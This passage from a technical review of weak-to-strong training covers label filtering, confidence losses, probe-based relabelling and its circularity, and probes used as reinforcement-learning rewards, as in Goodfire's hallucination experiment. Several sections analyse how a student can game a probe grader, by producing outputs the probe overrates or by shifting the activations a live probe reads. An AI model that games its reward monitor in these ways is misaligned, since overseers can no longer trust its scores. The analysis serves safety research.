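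Filtering requires more examples when the supervisor is poor. The Qwen3-0.6B supervisor solved 6.9% of puzzles, so it would have to attempt at least 690,000 to produce 50,000 labels of which 95% are correct. This is practical for chess, where labelling is automatic and puzzles are plentiful, but less so when each example is expensive to produce.

### A chain of students

A filtered student can become the supervisor of a larger one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a larger student on Qwen3-0.6B's filtered labels, used that student to label puzzles for the next, and continued up to Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of test puzzles when trained this way, 44.1% when trained directly on Qwen3-0.6B's filtered labels, and 46.1% when trained on filtered labels from an 8-billion-parameter supervisor.

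Without filtering, the chain hardly helped. The last student solved 39.1%, compared with 38.1% when training in one step. Each supervisor in the unfiltered chain passes on its mistakes along with its improvements. Filtering removes many of those mistakes before the next student trains.

The filtered chain still needs true labels, though, because each supervisor has different activations and so needs its own trust function, trained on puzzles with known answers. Someone with tens of thousands of labelled puzzles could also use them to train the final student directly. The evidence comes from one chain on one task, chosen because it had enough labels to fit a trust function at every step.

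### Keeping labels that match a prediction

Consensus-based retraining filters training examples without needing a separate labelled dataset to fit the filter. Das and colleagues, who proved the theorem about retraining, train a model on the noisy labels, use it to predict a label for every training example, and keep only the examples where the given and predicted labels agree. They then retrain the model on those examples.

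On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, filtering raised accuracy from 23.5% to 30.0% at the highest noise level, whereas retraining on all the predicted labels gave only 24.4%. The filter kept about 11% of the training images, and 76% of their labels were correct, compared with 22% in the full set. At the lowest noise level, the filter kept 56% of the images, and accuracy rose from 55.8% to 59.5%.

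Agreement is strong evidence when there are many classes, because two independent mistakes rarely pick the same wrong one. Suppose the given labels are 65% correct and the predictions 70% correct, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes. With C classes, the share of agreeing labels that are correct is

0.65 × 0.7 / (0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 / (C − 1))

This is 99.8% for 100 classes but only 81% for two. The binary tasks in most weak-to-strong experiments therefore benefit much less.

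The mistakes on CIFAR-100 weren't independent. If they had been, about 6% of the images would have passed the filter, and about 90% of their labels would have been correct. The filter kept more images than that, and more of their labels were false, probably in part because the network had copied some labels from its training data. Out-of-fold predictions would reduce this problem, as they do for relabelling.

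Filtering also helped in the DomainNet test with a noise correction, where relabelling added almost nothing. Retraining on the agreeing labels raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.8%. The method also worked on text, where a small language model that sorted news articles into four topics improved from 69.2% to 81.0% at the middle of three noise levels.

Most of this noise was random. Das and colleagues also report a benefit with labels containing real human mistakes, but their theorem doesn't cover consensus-based retraining. If the model learns a systematic mistake from its labels, the filter will keep the mislabeled examples, because the model's predictions will match the false labels.

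Another way to filter labels is to check whether several supervisors agree. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a model's biological reasoning by how much different automatic graders agree about it, and by how much they agree about the 20 most similar steps. Requiring both kinds of agreement should exclude steps on which the graders agree only by luck, but not mistakes that all the graders share.

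### The confidence loss

Mixing needs no decision about which labels to drop. In the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced, the second prediction comes from the student while it trains. For each example, the student's target is

target = (1 − α)·w + α·ŝ

Here w is the weak label, and ŝ is the student's current prediction, hardened to 1 if it is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The weight α is usually 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the target, which is lowest when the two are equal.

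The acid snow item has a weak label of 0.7, and the cut-off is 0.5. If the student currently predicts 0.2, the hardened prediction is 0 and the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Ordinary training would move the student's prediction towards 0.7, which is on the wrong side of the cut-off. The confidence loss moves it only towards 0.35, which is still on the correct side. If the student had started at 0.6, the hardened prediction would be 1 and the target would be 0.85, so the loss would strengthen the mistake.

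When α and the cut-off are both 0.5, the target is never on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's current prediction. An item's own weak label therefore can't reverse the student's prediction on that item, although training on other items can. This protects correct and mistaken predictions equally, so the loss depends on the student being mostly right by the time the term has much weight.

As with probe labels, a cut-off of 0.5 can put nearly every item in one class. EleutherAI avoided this by setting the cut-off to the median of the student's latest 32 predictions.

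EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the loss helps. The student did better with it than with ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but neither a paired t-test (p = .135) nor a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = .079) was significant. Chance would produce at least 16 wins out of 21 only 1.3% of the time, but both tests also use the size of the differences. Given their p-values, the differences must have tended to be larger on the datasets where the student did worse with the loss.

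EleutherAI also tried using the student's soft prediction instead of the hardened one, and using a loss that excluded items the student was already confident about. Neither was convincingly better than ordinary training.

Lang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter student with GPT-2 as supervisor and found that the confidence loss raised accuracy on SciQ from 77.9% to 82.2% but lowered it on BoolQ from 65.9% to 62.2%. When they replaced GPT-2 with Qwen-1.8B, the loss raised accuracy on BoolQ too, from 80.9% to 82.5%. Perhaps GPT-2's labels were so poor that the student was often wrong early in training, and the loss then strengthened those mistakes.

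### Choosing between the student's label and the weak label

Lang and colleagues combine selection with mixing. Their method estimates whether the student can answer each item. If so, it trains the student on its own answer, and otherwise it uses an adjusted weak label.

The estimate is P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Lang and colleagues asked Qwen-14B questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with true labels, and recorded which ones it answered correctly. They then added a classifier to the model and trained it to predict from a question whether the model would answer correctly. This training finetunes the whole model, so the classifier isn't a probe in the strict sense. The student learns P(IK) and the new task together by minimising the sum of the two losses.

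If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own label. The acid snow item, with a P(IK) of 13.4%, keeps its weak label, which the method then smooths towards the labels of similar items:

smoothed label = 0.9·w + 0.1·Σ aⱼlⱼ

Here lⱼ is the label of item j, either the student's or the supervisor's, and the weights aⱼ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to exp(z·zⱼ / 0.1), where z and zⱼ are the final-layer activations of the item being labeled and item j, so similar items count most. If the weak label for acid snow is 0.7 and the labels of similar items average 0.2, the smoothed label is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

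Smoothing changes labels much less than a nearest-neighbours probe does. Even if every similar item had a label of 0, smoothing would move a weak label below 0.5 only if it started below 0.56. Smoothing can therefore reverse only weak labels close to 0.5, which makes it a poor test of relabelling.

The full method beat all six alternative losses on all three datasets, with both supervisors. Its lead over the best alternative was between 0.9 and 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons and 0.06 points in the other. Lang and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor:

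| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning on weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Smoothing only | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| P(IK) training, but all weak labels kept | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Selection without smoothing | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

The student in the third row learned to predict P(IK) but never used its predictions to choose labels, and it still achieved about three-quarters of the full gain on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra training on a related task with true labels, rather than from selecting labels. Choosing labels item by item added a further 0.2 to 0.9 points, and smoothing added another 0.3 to 0.7.

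P(IK) also transferred unevenly. A classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, compared with 0.92 for one trained on SciQ. The ARC classifier's AUC was about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on GSM8K's maths problems, where a classifier trained on GSM8K reached 0.69. Like the trust function fitted to chess, the ARC classifier gave no useful signal on a task too unlike its training data.

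### Why filtering worked in some experiments and not in others

EleutherAI's filters made students worse overall, while those of Uzunoğlu and colleagues and Das and colleagues mostly made them better. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | EleutherAI | Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used to fit the filter | Weak labels | True labels, usually from another dataset | The noisy labels themselves |
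| Model whose activations or predictions the filter uses | Student | Supervisor | Student |
| Mistakes in the labels | A weak model's | A weak model's | Mostly random |
| Examples dropped | 10% in most cases | At least as many as had false labels, for multiple choice | 24–89% on CIFAR |
| Unfiltered comparison | All the weak labels | An equal number of weak labels, chosen at random | All the noisy labels |
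| Tasks | Text classification | Multiple choice, maths, chess | Images, news topics |

The labels used for fitting are a plausible cause, because a filter fitted to weak labels can learn the supervisor's systematic mistakes and then keep the labels that contain them. Das and colleagues succeeded with a filter fitted to noisy labels, but the mistakes in those labels were mostly random.

The filter's performance could also depend on whether it reads the supervisor's or the student's activations. The supervisor's activations may contain signs of its uncertainty that the student's activations don't. A filter on the student's activations has to identify the right answer and compare it with the weak label, which is harder if the student doesn't represent the answer clearly.

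Dropping only 10% of the examples limits how much a filter can help, but removing too few false labels shouldn't make the trained model worse. EleutherAI's filters may have done harm by dropping correctly labelled examples that were unusual and therefore useful for training.

None of these experiments isolates the cause. A first run could repeat EleutherAI's test with the same models, tasks and 10% cut, but with a filter fitted to true labels from another dataset. A second could fit the filter to the same true labels, but use the supervisor's activations instead of the student's. Each run would need two unfiltered students for comparison, one trained on all the weak labels and one on a random 90% of them, to separate the effect of better labels from the effect of having fewer.

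## Circularity when the probe and the student share a model

EleutherAI relabelled the data using probes on the activations of the same pretrained model that it then trained on the new labels. This requires only one model, but it makes the procedure partly circular. The probe labels add no new information about the task, the probe and the student are likely to make the same mistakes, and repeated relabelling can move the labels away from the truth. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

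### No new information

The probe labels depend only on the weak labels and the pretrained model's activations. Ordinary weak-to-strong training starts from the same labels and model, so the probe labels can't contain information about the true answers that ordinary training lacked. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) makes the same point about self-distillation, in which a model trains on the predictions of an earlier copy of itself.

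Relabelling can still help, because training rarely makes full use of its data. A student that memorises GPT-2's false label for the acid snow item does not use the evidence about that item in thousands of other labels, which a probe's label may reflect. But relabelling is then a form of regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training labels too closely. If it improves a student, a larger regularisation penalty might have done the same.

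New information can also enter through the experimenter's choices. If someone picks the layer, the penalty or the cut-off by checking probe labels against true labels, those true labels may explain part of the gain. The argument doesn't apply to probes fitted to trusted labels from other data, because those labels add information.

### Ridge regression as an example

The effect of relabelling is easy to calculate for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Suppose the probe and the student are both ridge regressions on the same fixed activations, with the classes coded as +1 and −1. The activations vary along a set of perpendicular directions. Let a direction's strength, s, be the sum of the squared activation values along it over the training examples.

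The labels are the sum of one component for each direction and a remainder that no linear function of the activations can match. Fitting removes the remainder and, at a penalty of λ, multiplies each component by

s / (s + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the fit keeps 0.9 of the component along a direction with s = 9 and 0.5 of the component along one with s = 1. Ordinary training would stop there, but relabelling fits again with these predictions as the new labels, which squares the factors to 0.81 and 0.25.

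A classifier with a cut-off at zero makes the same predictions if all its scores shrink by the same proportion, so only the ratio between the factors matters. Relabelling raises this ratio from 1.8 to 3.24. A single fit with a penalty of 3.5 has factors of 0.72 and 0.22, also a ratio of 3.24. With only these two directions, relabelling and the single fit would give the same classifier.

They differ once there is a third direction. If its strength is 0.1, relabelling keeps 0.008 of its component and the single fit keeps 0.028. In general, relabelling once at a penalty of 1 has the same effect as one fit that gives each direction its own penalty:

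s² / (s + 1)² = s / (s + λ′), where λ′ = 2 + 1/s

This penalty is 2.1 for s = 9, 3 for s = 1 and 12 for s = 0.1. Mobahi and colleagues prove more generally that any number of rounds of self-distillation is equivalent to a single regression with a suitably altered measure of similarity between examples. Relabelling is therefore one way to penalise weak directions more heavily.

Whether that helps depends on where the truth is. Suppose the labels contain a true signal of size 3 along one of the first two directions, plus random noise of variance 1 along both. If a fit keeps a fraction f of a direction's component, the expected squared error along that direction is

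(1 − f)² × signal² + f² × noise variance

Adding the errors for the two directions gives these totals:

| Direction of the true signal | One fit, penalty 1 | Relabelling, penalty 1 | One fit, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (s = 9) | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Weak (s = 1) | 3.31 | 5.78 | 1.87 |

Relabelling does slightly better than the best single penalty when the truth is along the strong direction, but it removes most of the signal when the truth is along the weak direction. In that case, a smaller penalty would have been far better.

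### Self-distillation under label noise

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, worked out when self-distillation beats the best penalty in linear regression. (Both also worked on the retraining theorem.) The student's target in their analysis is a mixture:

target = (1 − ξ) × given label + ξ × predicted label

Relabelling is the case ξ = 1. Das and Sanghavi show that increasing ξ from 0 to 1 reduces the error from random label noise but increases the error from shrinking the true signal.

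With the best ξ, self-distillation beats the best single penalty if, for example, the true function depends most on the strongest direction, less on the next strongest, and so on. This condition is close to the salience hypothesis. Das and Sanghavi also prove that in some cases even the best ξ doesn't improve on the best single penalty.

When the labels are very noisy, the best ξ can be above 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight. If the original label is 1, the prediction is 0.6 and ξ is 1.5, the student trains on a target of −0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is lower than both the label and the prediction. In a test on Caltech-256, a set of images in 257 classes, half the labels were false. Setting ξ = 1 raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and ξ = 1.5 raised it by 10.0.

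Das and Sanghavi ran their experiments with linear probes on frozen image networks. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in points, from retraining on the probe's soft predictions alone (ξ = 1). In the "similar classes" columns, false labels came only from classes that resemble the true one.

| False labels | Caltech-256, any class | Caltech-256, similar classes | CIFAR-100, any class | CIFAR-100, similar classes |
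|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 5.08 | 1.34 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 5.77 | 2.11 | 4.19 |

The gain grew with the noise, and there was none when every label was correct. These results probably overstate what relabelling would do for weak labels. Even in the "similar classes" columns, the mislabelled images were chosen at random, whereas a weak supervisor tends to fail on particular kinds of input. With this many classes, the true class is also still the most common label when half the labels are false, while in a two-class task the labels would be random. The main experiments used one untuned penalty, so a larger penalty might have produced some of the gain.

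Das and Sanghavi's theory for two classes shows that relabelling can work even when the first classifier repeats every false label in its training set. Suppose an example has a false label of 1, the other examples imply 0.2, and each fit predicts the average of the two. The first fit predicts 0.6, which is still wrong at a cut-off of 0.5. The second fit uses 0.6 as the label, so if the other examples still imply 0.2, it predicts 0.4, which is right. Rounding 0.6 to a hard label of 1 would restore the false label and lose this gain. The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that all pairs of training examples in the same class are equally similar.

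Whether relabelling helps also depends on the starting penalty. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, prove that the best mixture beats a single fit at almost any penalty other than the best one. The best ξ is positive if the penalty is too small and negative if it is too large. When the penalty is too large, relabelling further shrinks a signal that the first fit already shrank too much, which can make the result worse. EleutherAI's nearest-neighbours probe got steadily worse on most datasets as k rose above 50, so it may already have been averaging too much. If so, another round of smoothing could have done harm.

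When Dang and colleagues tuned both the mixture and the penalty, self-distillation beat the best single fit on two of four real datasets. They also describe a way to estimate the best ξ from the training data without fitting a separate student for each candidate value. But with weak labels, that estimate would measure how well the student predicts the weak supervisor's labels. This does little harm if the supervisor's mistakes are random, but if they are systematic, the estimate could favour a student that copies them.

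### When training also changes the features

In the ridge example, the student could only reweight fixed activations. Finetuning a real student updates the whole network, so it can strengthen a direction that was weak in the pretrained model, including one that predicts the supervisor's mistakes. The probe's labels contain only what the probe could express, so training on them may strengthen such a direction less. This is still regularisation, but it keeps the student close to its pretrained features in a way that a penalty on a linear probe doesn't reproduce.

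However, the probe's labels also lose any correct answers that the probe couldn't express. A student trained on these labels may recover some of those answers through its own generalisation.

The ridge calculation may still be a fair approximation for some networks, because very wide networks can behave like regression on fixed features. But these features depend on the whole network, not on one layer's activations, so the probe and the student would shrink different directions by different amounts, and relabelling would no longer square each factor. Das and Sanghavi left experiments with full finetuning to future work.

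### Why agreement isn't evidence of accuracy

A student trained on probe labels will usually agree with the probe, because it is trained to. A student trained on the weak labels instead is still likely to share the probe's mistakes, because both start from the same activations. In the ridge example, if the supervisor's mistake is along the strong direction, the probe keeps 90% of it and a student trained on the probe labels keeps 81%, so the two agree closely even though both are wrong.

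When two sources are each right on 70% of yes/no items, the answers they agree on are right 84% of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the probe and the student are both wrong on 25% of items and that each is wrong alone on another 5%. They agree on 90% of items, far more than independent sources would, but the agreed answer is right on only 72% of those, barely better than the 70% for either source alone.

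Das and colleagues' consensus-based filtering is less exposed to this problem because the mistakes in their given labels were mostly random. When a probe and a student share a network, comparing them doesn't involve a similarly independent source of labels.

The most relevant evidence on shared mistakes comes from studies in which language models judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Scoring a student with a probe on its own network could inflate its apparent accuracy in the same way. These studies compare outputs rather than activations, and they use separate models, so a probe and a student built on the same network probably share more mistakes than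 a judge and the model it scores.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a majority vote of 32 models beat the best single model on only one of three language-reasoning datasets. On one dataset, all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been far below one. This doesn't prove that the models share a particular flaw, because mistakes can also cluster when some items are harder than others.

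Better models don't solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes, and cites earlier work in which models' mistakes became more similar as capability increased. A stronger student could therefore be right more often, but its agreement with a probe could still be poor evidence that a particular answer is right.

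### Repeated relabelling and drift

If one round of relabelling helps, it is tempting to repeat it. EleutherAI tried this with the finetuned student's predictions instead of a probe's, and called the method strong-to-strong training:

1. Finetune a student on the weak labels.
2. Replace the weak labels with the student's predictions for the same examples.
3. Finetune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the new labels.
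4. Relabel the examples again with that copy's predictions, and finetune another fresh copy.

The idea was to limit overfitting. Even if a copy learned to imitate its labels exactly, it would do no worse than the student that produced them and might do better. The two rounds gave no consistent improvement over the original student. All these students probably also trained with the confidence loss, which already mixes the student's predictions into its targets, so there may have been little left to gain.

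Two rounds are too few to show what happens in the long run. EleutherAI suggests that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

The ridge example shows why. Each extra fit multiplies the strong component by another 0.9 and the weak one by another 0.5:

| Number of fits | Strong component kept (s = 9) | Weak component kept (s = 1) | Ratio |
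|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 357 |

In a single fit, the ratio never exceeds 9, which is the ratio of the two strengths, however large the penalty. Repeated relabelling has no such limit, and after ten fits the labels contain almost nothing but the strong direction. If only the weak direction tracked the truth, later rounds can't recover it, because they no longer use the original labels.

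Mobahi and colleagues prove a similar result for a more general kind of regression, in which each fit must match its targets to within a fixed average error. The targets shrink with each round until predicting zero for every example falls within that error, and the solution collapses to zero. In their example, which uses noisy points from a sine wave, relabelling improved the curve at first, then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit. Hardening the labels after each round would prevent the collapse, but it wouldn't generally restore the weak components.

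Whole neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed the same rise and fall. Test accuracy improved for some rounds and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. Those labels were correct, so the decline in test accuracy came from underfitting, not from the student copying a supervisor's mistakes.

*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) shows, however, that further rounds of linear regression never do harm if the original labels stay in the mixture and each round uses the best mixing weight. At best, repeated self-distillation reduces the excess error, compared with a single round, by a factor close to the number of directions in the data. Gains that large require the truth to lie entirely along the strongest direction, and no two directions to have the same strength. On real regression datasets, the method reduced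 the error by up to 47%.

Pareek and colleagues choose the weights by checking the final model on validation data. If only weak labels are available for that check, this choice could also favour imitation. Keeping the weak labels in the mixture stops the truth from fading out of the targets, but it also preserves the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

### Eliciting what the model already knows

One reply to the circularity objection is that a strong model doesn't need new information if its activations already contain the answers. Relabelling then only has to elicit those answers, so it makes sense to use the model's own features. The ridge example supports this reply only when the truth lies along the strong direction, where relabelling removes noise and keeps most of the signal. The reply fails when the truth lies along the weak direction, although the activations contain the truth there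 too.

Canavan and colleagues tested both situations with the same political statements. When the prompts asked for each statement's political leaning, every method's predictions matched leaning better than factual correctness, as intended. When the prompts asked for factual correctness, nearly every method's predictions still matched leaning better. Someone who saw only the first test would have concluded that the methods elicit whatever the prompt asks for.

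When the prompts asked whether comments were sexually explicit, only one method clearly followed explicitness more than toxicity. That method reuses the model's own answers as examples, much like repeated relabelling. Repetition therefore doesn't always lead to the most salient feature, perhaps because every round of this method includes the question. A student trained on probe labels may not be given the question, in which case only the labels specify the task.

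The hardest case is a preference that the model has no reason to expect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives the example of a preference for poems that mention the sun. Weak labels would contain some evidence of this preference, but if mention of the sun were a weak direction in the activations, each round of relabelling would remove more of that evidence. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, since people use these methods mainly when they have no true labels to check against.

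### Which part of the circle each remedy breaks

Out-of-fold prediction stops the probe from copying an example's own weak label, but it adds no information and leaves shared mistakes in place, because the supervisor and the features are still the same. It also may not improve the student. In an idealised case, Dang and colleagues found that training on the first model's predictions for fresh examples was no better than training on its predictions for the examples it had been fitted to.

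Using another model's activations adds information from that model's pretraining. It should also make the probe's mistakes less similar to the student's, though perhaps not by much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with specialised grading models and found correlated mistakes even across vendors. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the judges fell into two lineages with different biases, so agreement within a lineage overstated their reliability. If the aim is to reduce shared mistakes, the second model should therefore come from a different lineage. The weak supervisor's mistakes may still be salient in both models, and if the second model is much better than the student, one could train that model instead.

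Running the probe on a frozen copy of the pretrained student prevents training from changing the activations that the probe uses. The basic relabelling procedure already has this protection, because it computes all the labels before finetuning. The protection matters more when a probe supplies rewards during training, since the student could learn to change the activations that determine its score. But freezing the copy doesn't prevent drift. In the ridge example, repeated fitting removed the weak direction even though the features were fixed. The probe also still shares its features with the student. Freezing gives up a possible benefit too, since in Burns and colleagues' experiments finetuning on weak labels made the true answers easier to read from the activations.

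Of these remedies, only true labels from outside the loop add direct information about which answers are right. They can also counter drift if each round uses new ones, as in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chain of students, where every new supervisor needed its own trust function fitted to true labels. EleutherAI also concludes that confirming a model has generalised as intended requires a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. But a probe fitted to true labels still uses the student's features and can fail on the same items as the student. Their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right unless someone has compared both with true labels on that task.

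## A probe as the grader in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the student writes new outputs, the probe scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the probe overrates some kind of output, the student will produce more of it. In relabelling, the student can't affect which examples the probe labels, because the set is fixed.

Many reinforcement-learning methods limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p₀(y) be the original probability of an output y, r(y) its score, and β the strength of the penalty. Training is then optimal when the probability of each output is proportional to

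p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose 1% of the student's outputs are bad but score 0.95 on the probe, and the other 99% score 0.60. In a fixed dataset, this mistake would make 1% of the labels wrong. Under full optimisation, the bad outputs grow to 25% of all outputs if β is 0.1, and to 92% if β is 0.05. The same growth helps when the highest-scoring outputs are the best ones.

### Features as Rewards

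The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google. They wanted it to make fewer false claims in long factual answers, and to withdraw or correct the ones it did make. The procedure has five steps:

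1. Gemma answers about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, four times each.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picks out the factual claims, about 65 per answer, and checks each one twice with web search. It marked 23% of nearly 5 million claims as unsupported. These count as hallucinations.
3. For each unsupported claim, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation. Gemini grades the retractions and corrections, again with web search.
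4. The researchers fit four probes to Gemini's labels, using the original Gemma's activations. One probe locates claims, one estimates whether a claim is a hallucination, one grades corrections and one grades retractions.
5. A copy of Gemma, the student, writes new answers. The first two probes flag doubtful claims, and the student makes 32 attempts at dealing with each. A grading probe scores the attempts, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

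These probes are small attention networks that combine activations from many tokens, so they are more flexible than the linear probes in most relabelling experiments. During training, they read the activations of the original Gemma as it processes the student's text. The weights of both the probes and the original Gemma stay fixed.

The reward also included safeguards. The original Gemma, answering in text, checked whether each attempt was readable and specific. Unreadable attempts scored −0.2 and vague ones scored 0. Prasad and colleagues also capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and added an adjustable penalty to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

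The balance between retractions and corrections had to be managed because the student favored retractions early in training. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted 50% of the hallucinations that the probes caught, up from 13%, but corrected only 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Retracting is easier because the student doesn't need to know the right answer. The penalty on retractions started at zero and grew while they were too common. By step 360, the student retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

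### The parts of the 58%

Hallucinations fell by 58% with the whole system running. The table breaks this down for an average answer, using the paper's results from three training runs.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of original total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Student alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Student, inserting corrections and retractions as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
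| Same, after counting what the insertions fix and damage | 7.4 | 13% |

The 35% comes from the student making fewer false claims after an inserted phrase like "actually, let me check that". It also makes about 7% fewer claims in total, which may explain a small part of the drop. The 13% is a net figure, because the insertions resolve 3.1 hallucinations per answer but damage 0.9 true claims that the probes flagged by mistake.

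The student alone achieves only 10 points of the 58% reduction. The other 48 require the monitoring probes to run while the student writes. The 58% figure also uses best-of-32 sampling, in which the student makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and a probe picks the highest-scoring attempt from whichever type is in the majority, retractions or corrections. This sampling adds little, since the paper's results imply a 57% reduction with a single attempt. With a single attempt and the same monitoring, the untrained Gemma already achieves 31%, so training accounts for about 26 points.

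The monitor missed 44% of the student's hallucinations. Training also made the student worse at handling false alarms. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma stood by it about 38% of the time, but the trained student almost never did. This is because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0, whether or not it was true. About 3% of answers went badly wrong. In one, the student denied knowing a real court case and then kept retracting its own statements about it.

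Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed. The largest fall was two points, on MMLU.

### Cost and alternatives

For the first 300 training steps, grading every attempt with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. Running the probes cost $3,818, which Goodfire reports as a roughly 90-fold saving. This comparison leaves out the cost of fitting the probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 attempts to provide labels for the two grading probes, which would cost around $23,000 at the same price. Including that cost reduces the saving on a single run to about 13-fold, though later runs could reuse the labels.

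Having Gemma grade its own attempts in text would be cheaper. Prasad and colleagues tested this on the untrained model. With one attempt per flagged claim, Gemma resolved 17% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught. Choosing among 256 attempts by Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings raised this to 22%, while choosing by probe score raised it to 34%. In an earlier version of the project, a student trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than before. The researchers didn't repeat that run with their final method because of the cost.

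The probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma was only given a prompt, so this comparison doesn't show that activations are better than text for grading. A fairer test would compare the probes with a version of Gemma finetuned to predict the same grades in text.

The researchers also finetuned Gemma on the data used to train the grading probes, which is closer to training on a fixed dataset. With monitoring and insertions, this reduced hallucinations by 39.4%, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with one attempt per claim. Without insertions, the finetuned model hallucinated as much as the original. This was a single run, but it suggests that the student learned more from the probes' scores on new outputs than from the probes' training data.

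### What the experiment shows about circularity

The probes and the student both start from Gemma, but the labels used to fit the probes came from a stronger model with web search, so they could add information that Gemma lacked. Nobody refitted the probes to the student's outputs, so repeated relabelling couldn't cause drift. The experiment therefore avoids most of the circularity of training a model on labels from its own probe, and it can't show whether a probe fitted to weak labels would work as a grader.

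The method is still partly circular, because the probes may share errors with the student, and the checks for readability and specificity also came from Gemma.

The evaluation has a separate problem, because Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If Gemini wrongly accepts a kind of correction, the probe will reward it, the student will learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the student cited a study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)", then withdrew the citation and wrote that numerous studies support the general point. Gemini graded this as a successful correction, but a stricter grader might call it a retraction. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces the risk of gross errors but doesn't replace evaluation by a different grader.

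### Frozen and live probes

A frozen reward probe uses activations from a fixed copy of the network, while a live one uses activations from the student as it trains. Freezing stops the student from raising its score by changing its activations, but the student can still produce text that the frozen probe scores too highly.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether their grading probes still worked on the trained student's activations. They used the probes to choose among the student's 32 attempts for each flagged claim. The chosen attempts resolved 55.5% of the caught hallucinations when the probes ran on the original Gemma's activations and 55.3% when they ran on the student's. A developer could therefore deploy the system without keeping a second copy of the network.

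Independent work gives some reason to expect this. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the neurons that best predict whether a model will answer correctly. In two models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, the positions of these neurons overlapped more than expected by chance.

However, the test with the student's activations doesn't show that a live probe would be a safe reward. The student had trained against scores from frozen activations, so training had never rewarded it for changing what the probe reads. A proper comparison would train two students the same way, one with a frozen probe and one with a live one, and grade both independently.

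The general concern is that training against a probe can teach a model to score well on the probe without learning the intended behaviour. Prasad and colleagues argue that in their experiment the behaviour was easier to learn than a way around the frozen probe, but add that further optimisation could plausibly change this.

### Later experiments with frozen probes

No independent group appears to have repeated the Gemma experiment. The closest follow-up shares an author with it and applies the method to a different problem. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a model to write tasks that another model, the solver, can solve sometimes but not always. For code puzzles, the target was a task the solver gets right in one to three of eight tries. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the task-writing model and learned from past solver runs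 to predict whether a task would meet this target.

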